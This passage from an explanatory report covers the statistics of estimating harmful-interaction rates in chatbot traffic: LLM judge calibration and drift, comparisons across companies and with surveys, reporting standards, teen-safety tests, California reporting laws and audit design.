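Fiedler suggests checking whether the interval for the difference in J includes zero before sharing a calibration, but passing this check isn't enough. On maths questions, the interval included zero for both judges, and Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. Yet the shared calibration put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both estimates excluded zero. Raw comparisons can be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by about the same amount, so its raw difference of 2.5 points almost matched the true 2.6.

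Switching to a different estimator doesn't remove the need for new labels. Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator when it must use calibration from another model.

### Shared calibration when the event is rare

The MMLU-Pro judges were weak and most of the answers were correct, so the size of those errors doesn't carry over to rare harms. Fiedler's formula for the bias does. If θ is the new model's true rate and the calibration comes from the old model:

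bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J for the old model

When θ is small, the first term nearly vanishes and the second keeps almost all its weight. Suppose 0.10% of replies are bad under both models, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity on the old one. The judge's performance on the new model could then change the estimates like this:

| Judge's performance on the new model | Change in the flag rate | Change after correcting with the old error rates |
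|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% | −16% | −33% |
| Specificity rises from 99.9% to 99.95% | −26% | −56% |
| Specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.85% | +26% | +56% |

A change of 0.05 percentage points in specificity distorts the comparison more than a change of 30 points in sensitivity. The specificity change also barely affects J, so the check Fiedler suggests would not detect it.

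Analysts would need about 47,000 labelled non-cases from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99.95%. Auditing the flags requires far fewer labels. If people read 400 random flags from each model, they would find that precision had risen from about 47% to 64% in the second row. Multiplying each flag rate by its precision gives a true-positive rate of about 0.09% of all traffic for both models, and the audits would measure the ratio between the two rates to within about 13%. The analysts would still need evidence that recall was the same for both models.

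### Replacing or updating the judge

The judge can change while the chatbot stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 in a system that scores proposals. With the same prompts and threshold, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, and the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. The paper also disputes the common belief that newer judges are just stricter, so analysts can't assume which way an upgrade will shift the results.

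The most direct remedy is to run the new judge on the old sample. Suppose a company published a rate of 0.20% last year with its old judge and gets 0.14% this year with a new one. If the new judge flags 0.12% of last year's conversations, the rate measured by the same judge has risen from 0.12% to 0.14%, and the apparent fall came from changing judges. This requires no new human labels, but it does require the old conversations. If the company has deleted them, it can run both judges on current traffic for a few weeks before retiring the old one.

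Judges accessed through another company's service can also change without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, into new conversations at regular intervals. Because the anchors and their labels stay the same, a shift in the anchor scores suggests that the judge has changed. If the measured rate of harmful interactions changes but the anchor scores don't, the cause is the chatbot or its traffic.

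*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a similar fixed audit set and gives an example log in which the judge's kappa against human labels starts at 0.61. A fall to 0.58 after a model update passes the check, but a later fall to 0.53 triggers a warning and recalibration.

For rare harms, a small audit set isn't sensitive enough to changes in the judge's false-positive rate. If that rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of false flags among 1,000 ordinary conversations would rise only from one to two. Adding many borderline conversations would make a change in the judge easier to notice, but the share of them it flagged wouldn't measure its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

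Anchors also can't detect the problem in the example of the 27% improvement. The judge missed more bad responses because the new model wrote differently, but the judge itself hadn't changed, so it would score the old anchors exactly as before. Anchors would also miss such a problem in Anthropic's study of user feedback, which used one classifier for every month while the underlying Claude models changed. Analysts need both a fixed audit set, to check the judge, and fresh labels for each new model.

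A judge's average error rate can also change with the mix of conversations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a stratified correction that lets the error rates differ between kinds of output.

### Checking the rate every week

An ordinary 95% interval applies when the analyst has fixed the timing of the analysis in advance. Suppose a company compares each week's rate with a known baseline and investigates whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the true rate stays at the baseline and the weeks are independent, the company has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A company that checks every week and publishes when the figures look good has the same problem.

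A simple solution is to divide the 5% by the number of planned checks. For 52 checks, this means investigating only differences of more than about 3.3 standard errors, instead of 1.96.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so analysts can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, build such sequences from model labels and human audits. Their method is more likely to send an item for human audit if its label is hard to predict, but it gives every item some chance of an audit and weights the results to account for the different chances. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best existing method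 needed about 1,100.

An interval that wide is useless for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. Estimating a rate that low would require far more labels. The method also assumes that the traffic and the true rate stay the same. After a new model or a large shift in use, analysts should start a new sequence, or the old data will obscure the change they want to detect.

### From a benchmark to live traffic

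Developers often compare models on a benchmark instead of in live traffic. Both models get the same prompts, so changes in the mix of prompts can't affect the comparison. But the size of the improvement on the benchmark applies to live traffic only if the new model reduces the failures that users encounter by the same proportion.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 bad replies a week, 50 of them in long, deliberately difficult conversations. If a new model fails on 65% fewer conversations in a benchmark containing only that kind, and its other replies are no better, bad replies in production fall by about 33 a week, or 3%. The 2025 tests that OpenAI designed around its existing models' weaknesses could show a similar gap between improvement on the tests and improvement in production. In the data from Williams and colleagues, test results didn't reliably predict even whether rates in production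 would rise or fall.

OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model keeps the mix of conversations fixed and realistic, but it can't show how users would respond to the new model as a conversation continued. People also still need to check how accurately the judge grades each model's answers.

### Rates from different companies

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of Claude interactions. These nearly equal figures don't show which chatbot is safer, because OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted interactions that could leave a user with false beliefs.

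Even with the same definition and unit, the two services would have different mixes of traffic. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the data from Chatterji and colleagues, while software development made up about 40% of the Claude interactions. If crises appeared in 0.10% of non-programming traffic on both services and in no programming traffic, the overall rates would be about 0.096% for ChatGPT and 0.060% for Claude.

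The companies' judges may disagree too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that how much they disagreed depended on the safety criterion. To compare rates fairly, the companies therefore need to use the same definition, unit and exclusions, and calibrate each judge on the traffic it labels. They would then have to standardise their rates to a common mix of subjects, or compare them subject by subject.

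### Chatbot rates and population surveys

Comparisons with surveys of the general population raise a further problem, because the periods differ. Platformer cited a survey in which 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 reported serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, but the survey covers a year and OpenAI's figure covers a week, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are at lower risk.

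Converting a weekly rate to a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people recur. If the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, a weekly rate of 0.15% is also 0.15% over a year. If they are different users each week, the yearly rate is 7.8%. Both figures assume a fixed group of users who are active all year.

The survey also counts people who had such thoughts, while OpenAI counts people who typed explicit signs of planning or intent. A rough conversion is:

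expected weekly share = yearly share × (affected weeks per year / 52) × share who reveal it to the chatbot in such a week

If people in the survey's 12.6% have these thoughts in an average of six weeks a year, and one in ten writes something explicit to ChatGPT in each of those weeks, the expected weekly share is 0.145%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. It would be about 0.05% with two affected weeks, and about 0.58% with 12 affected weeks and one in five disclosing. The same two published figures could mean that ChatGPT's users are at higher, lower or equal risk, depending on these unknown values.

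Researchers could make a more direct comparison by asking a random sample of ChatGPT users the survey's question about the past year, then comparing their answers with those of survey respondents of the same age and country.

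## Reporting an estimate and checking it from outside

Readers need more than a percentage and a short description of the event to judge a published rate or compare it with another. They also need to know how the company produced the rate.

### What a published figure should state

A published estimate should give at least the following:

| Item | What to state | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
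| Event | The full definition, the lowest severity that counts and the rules for borderline cases | See what the rate includes |
| Unit and denominator | Messages, conversations or user-weeks, and the total number in the period | Turn the percentage into a number of cases |
| Dates and exclusions | The period covered, and how much traffic the sample leaves out and why | See whose conversations the rate describes |
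| Sample | The number of units and users, and how analysts drew them | Calculate the sampling error |
| Flags | The number flagged, with the judge's version, prompt and threshold | Repeat the measurement later |
| Reference labels | Who labelled, how many units they read, whether they were blinded, and how often they agreed | Judge how settled the "truth" is |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity, with intervals and the source of the calibration set | Check the correction or try another one |
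| Correction | The formula and the uncorrected rate | See how far the correction moved the result |
| Interval | A range that includes calibration error as well as sampling error | See which other rates fit the data |

OpenAI's October 2025 post briefly described the events and the units but included almost nothing else on this list. A company could publish all nine items without revealing anything a user wrote.

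Here is how a report might cover them for one event. The company and all the numbers are invented:

> In February, users stated current thoughts of suicide in an estimated 0.10% to 0.15% of eligible ExampleChat conversations (95% interval). The definition, printed in the appendix, excludes fiction, past thoughts and worries about someone else. ExampleChat had 1.1 billion conversations that month. We excluded the 18% that came from business accounts or users under 18, or that users had deleted. We drew 2,000,000 of the rest at random, from 1.8 million users. A language model flagged 3,000 of these, or 0.15%. The appendix gives its version, prompt and threshold. Two clinicians, who did not know what the model had flagged, read the same random sample of 600 flagged and 12,000 unflagged conversations. Both marked 370 conversations as cases, only the first marked 55, only the second marked 45,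 and neither marked 12,130 (kappa 0.88). A third clinician settled the disagreements, leaving 420 cases among the flagged conversations and none among the unflagged. The model's specificity is about 99.955% (99.949% to 99.960%). We found no missed cases, but sensitivity could be as low as 76%. Multiplying the flag rate by the precision of 70% gives 0.105%. The upper end of our interval also allows for missed cases.

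An interval covering only sampling error would run from 0.145% to 0.155%, around the uncorrected flag rate, and would exclude the corrected estimate. Most of the full interval's width comes from cases the model may have missed.

At five minutes per conversation, the two clinicians would need 2,100 hours between them, nearly all of it for the unflagged conversations. A company that can't afford this could have them read just the 600 flagged ones, which would take each clinician 50 hours. It could then report that the prevalence is at least about 0.10%, and say that it can't give an upper limit.

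### Adler's demand for proof

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated the mental-health problems associated with ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, responded in *The New York Times* two weeks later, the day after OpenAI published its figures. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* quotes him as saying "Prove it" and arguing that people deserve "more than just a company's word".

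In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of his article, Adler proposes that OpenAI publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data. He calls the new figures a small step but objects that OpenAI left out earlier figures for comparison. Without them, readers can't tell whether a rate of 0.15% is an improvement or a deterioration.

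Three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies made similar criticisms for Georgetown Law (2025). They noted that OpenAI didn't describe its method in detail, explain why it chose these conditions rather than others, such as substance abuse, or commit to regular updates.

Privacy is one of several reasons companies have given for disclosing so little. Staff usually check a classifier by reading conversations that it flags, and Akpinar and colleagues point out that this exposes users' conversations to reviewers. They suggest using synthetic conversations and outside datasets instead, but warn that a classifier's calibration may not carry over to live traffic. A prevalence estimate depends on the classifier being well calibrated on that traffic. Protecting privacy justifies limiting who reads the conversations, but it gives companies little reason to withhold how many conversations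 reviewers read and how many they confirmed.

OpenAI's other reasons are that its methods are still developing and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Publishing error rates is more important when methods are immature, because readers can't otherwise tell how immature they are. The comparability problem is real, but running the new classifier on an old sample solves much of it. Adler's quarterly reports would need the same step.

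Secrecy is easier to defend for misuse. If a company revealed that its classifier misses 70% of one kind of request, people who want to make such requests would learn something useful. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its number of clusters secret. A user in crisis would gain no similar advantage from knowing a suicide classifier's recall. For misuse, a company could give the sensitive details to an auditor and publish only the corrected estimate.

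### What public and donated conversations can show

Researchers outside the companies can study conversations that users have donated, posted online or agreed to share. Akpinar and colleagues ran four detectors on 6,237 chatbot responses from DelusionEval, whose conversations come from the same group of participants as the delusion study by Moore and colleagues. Each detector looked for the same eight risky behaviours, such as claiming to be conscious:

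| Detector | Responses with at least one flag | Precision on a smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical classifier | 37.8% | 65.6% |
| Small neural network | 32.7% | 67.9% |
| LLM judge | 21.5% | 88.4% |
| Screener followed by the judge | 14.9% | 96.6% |

The highest flag rate is about 2.5 times the lowest, although the detectors judged the same responses using the same definitions. The headline share of responses containing a risky behaviour would be more than a third using the first detector and about one in seven using the last.

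The precision figures come from a separate public set of 177 responses, on which a person reviewed every flag. Multiplying them by the flag rates does not give a reliable estimate. It would put correct flags on about 25%, 22%, 19% and 14% of responses, which would imply a true rate of at least 25%. But the precision figures count each behaviour in a response separately, while the flag rates count whole responses. The first two detectors also flagged far more on the larger set than on the smaller one, and the judge rejected many of the extra flags, so their precision there is probably lower.

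Akpinar and colleagues say they can't estimate recall or prevalence in the population because nobody read a representative sample of the responses that the detectors left unflagged. Behaviours also tend to repeat within a conversation. After a response with a given behaviour, the next one was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as an average response to be flagged for the same behaviour (excluding one behaviour that was too rare to measure). The 6,237 responses come from only 705 conversations, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent responses.

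Every participant had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, so even perfect labels on these logs wouldn't show what share of ordinary users are harmed. The logs are useful for studying how such conversations develop and for testing whether a judge recognises real cases.

Posted excerpts have a different bias. Akpinar and colleagues' 2,123 Replika excerpts came from 1,038 people who had posted them on Reddit. People are more likely to post a funny, moving or alarming exchange than a routine one, and they choose where the excerpt starts and ends. If a user receives 1,000 replies, five of them disturbing, and posts only those five, disturbing replies make up 0.5% of the replies received but 100% of those posted.

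WildChat is closer to ordinary use, which is why Akpinar and colleagues included it. But its users were self-selected, and the version in their study had been filtered for toxic content and personal information. The toxicity filter can remove the conversations that a study of harm is meant to count, and the personal information filter could remove a conversation in which someone in crisis gives a name or phone number. WildChat's conversations were also with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often current models behave badly.

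These biases don't cancel. Donated logs and posted excerpts probably contain too many harmful conversations, while a filtered collection may contain too few, and the data don't show by how much.

### Test accounts and the company's own numbers

Outsiders can also write the conversations themselves. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, did this to test the version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. It ran more than 4,000 prompts from test accounts, about half before the launch and half after, and describes the tests in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

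The testers know what each "teenager" disclosed, so they can count the cases that the safeguards missed without reading thousands of unflagged conversations, as they would have to if they sampled live traffic.

To test alerts to parents, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life and a 13-year-old who asked how to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

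The parent accounts received four alerts during the wider tests, which ran for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

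OpenAI disputed the results. According to Geo News (2026), its spokesperson said that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI had told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. Common Sense Media found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

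How much the test shows depends on the size of the second group. If 12 independent accounts had been linked long enough and none produced an alert, the system would catch at most about 22% of such conversations, with 95% confidence. With six accounts, the limit would be 39%, and with one account, 95%. The accounts shared only four scripts, so they weren't fully independent and the true limits are higher. Publishing the linking time and result for each account would let readers estimate the limit themselves.

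The conclusion about account history is less certain than the finding that alerts were missing. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had presumably also been linked for much longer than the new ones. To separate the two explanations, testers could link an account, use it for homework for several weeks, and then disclose a crisis.

Common Sense Media also tested how often ChatGPT refers teenagers for help. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of such prompts before the launch and 23% after it. If each of the 201 prompts ran once in each period, the ten-point fall has an interval of about 1 to 19 points.

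The teen settings may not have caused the fall, because the underlying model could have changed between the two periods, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, gets some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation.

Like the results of any test suite, these don't show how many teenagers disclose a crisis to ChatGPT in live traffic or how many get a bad answer.

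OpenAI, which has the live traffic, published its first report on teenage use on the same day as the Common Sense Media study. Geo News reported that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations that included a reminder to take a break, the user paused or left within five minutes.

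These figures describe real users but leave the important questions unanswered. An average can be low even if some users spend hours a day on ChatGPT. If 98% of teenagers spent ten minutes a day on it and 2% spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The figure for break reminders needs a comparison group, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes without a reminder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) also reports that more than 80% of the teenagers with sessions over three hours had made at least one request related to learning, but a teenager who asked a single homework question would count toward that figure, whatever the rest of the session was about.

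The press accounts contain no rate of crisis conversations, but OpenAI should be able to produce part of one. Its head of youth and families told Engadget at the launch that employees review all flagged content before the company alerts a parent, so the reviewers' decisions could give the precision of the flags. OpenAI could publish how many teenagers it flagged in a month, how many its reviewers confirmed and how many had a parent it alerted. Dividing the number confirmed by the number of active teenagers with a linked parent would give a lower bound on prevalence in that group. Outside tests could then give a rough idea of recall, although scripted disclosures may be easier to spot than real ones.

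### What California requires companies to report

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. Under the final text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, they must report how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

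According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version would have required companies to report different counts: how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject. Companies would also have had to undergo regular independent audits and, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, publish a summary of the findings.

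The number of referral notifications doesn't measure prevalence. It has no denominator, so a large service will report more than a small one with the same rate. It can also count one user 20 times in a year and another only once. It includes notifications sent to people who weren't at risk and leaves out people at risk who received none.

Counting referrals to estimate how many conversations involve a suicidal user can make a safer chatbot look worse. Suppose two services each have 1,000 such conversations. The first gives a referral in 900 of them and in 600 harmless conversations, so it reports 1,500. The second gives a referral in 400 of them and nowhere else, so it reports 400. The first appears to have almost four times as many conversations with suicidal users, although it has the same number and gives referrals in more than twice as many of them.

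In tests by Common Sense Media, the share of crisis prompts that drew a hotline number fell from 33% to 23%, although the testers sent the same prompts. If each hotline number counted as one referral, the referral count would have fallen by 30% with no change in what users disclosed.

A regulator could turn referrals into an estimate if companies supplied more information:

prevalence = (referrals × share that were correct) / (referrals per detected case × share of cases detected × total conversations)

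Here, a detected case is a conversation with a suicidal user that received at least one referral. SB 243's count gives only the first term. The earlier version's count of detections would have been closer to a flag rate, but would still have needed a denominator and a correction for errors. The audits could have provided the error rates if auditors had read a random sample.

The counts may also leave out the largest services. In a later analysis, the California Legislature contrasts companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai with general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

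A second California law, Adam's Law, takes effect in July 2027. *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three of its requirements, which concern crisis referrals, alerts to parents and age checks. An inspector can use scripted accounts to test compliance with all three, but those tests would not measure how often harmful interactions occur in live traffic.

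### How an auditor could check an estimate without publishing chats

The former officials writing for Georgetown Law want government agencies to conduct independent audits, or at least to be able to review them. For a prevalence estimate, an audit could work like this:

1. The company fixes the definition, the judge and the list of eligible conversations before it knows which ones the auditor will read. It gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of the list and the judge's labels, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.
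2. The auditor draws random flagged and unflagged conversations from the list.
3. Clinicians working for the auditor read them on the company's computers, where they can't copy the text. They don't see the judge's labels.
4. The auditor calculates the estimate and publishes the counts, error rates, exclusions and interval. The conversations stay with the company.

The list needs checking, because a company could leave out awkward conversations by mistake or on purpose. During the period, the auditor could hold scripted conversations, for example 60 of them, from accounts that the company doesn't know about, and later look for them on the list. If all 60 are there, the rule of three suggests that the list omits at most 5% of conversations like them. The auditor would then remove the scripted conversations from the estimate.

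Checking a company's claim about precision can take much less reading than making the original estimate. Suppose a company says that 90% of its flags are correct. An auditor has clinicians review 30 randomly chosen flags and rejects the claim if they confirm 22 or fewer. If the claim is true, the auditor would wrongly reject it less than 1% of the time. The
auditor would reject it more than 99% of the time if the true precision were 50%.

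Missed cases are harder to check, because the auditor would still have to read tens of thousands of random unflagged conversations to put a low upper bound on their number. The auditor can do a partial check with less reading by running a different classifier over the unflagged conversations and having the clinicians read those with the highest scores. If the clinicians find many cases there, the company's recall figure is too high. If they find none, both classifiers may be missing the same cases, so this check can't replace the random sample.

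An audit still exposes private conversations to a few more people. The auditor could ask a random group of users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The company can partly test for this by running its judge on both groups' conversations and giving the auditor only the two flag rates. If users who refuse have twice the flag rate of those who agree, an estimate based only on those who agree is probably too low.
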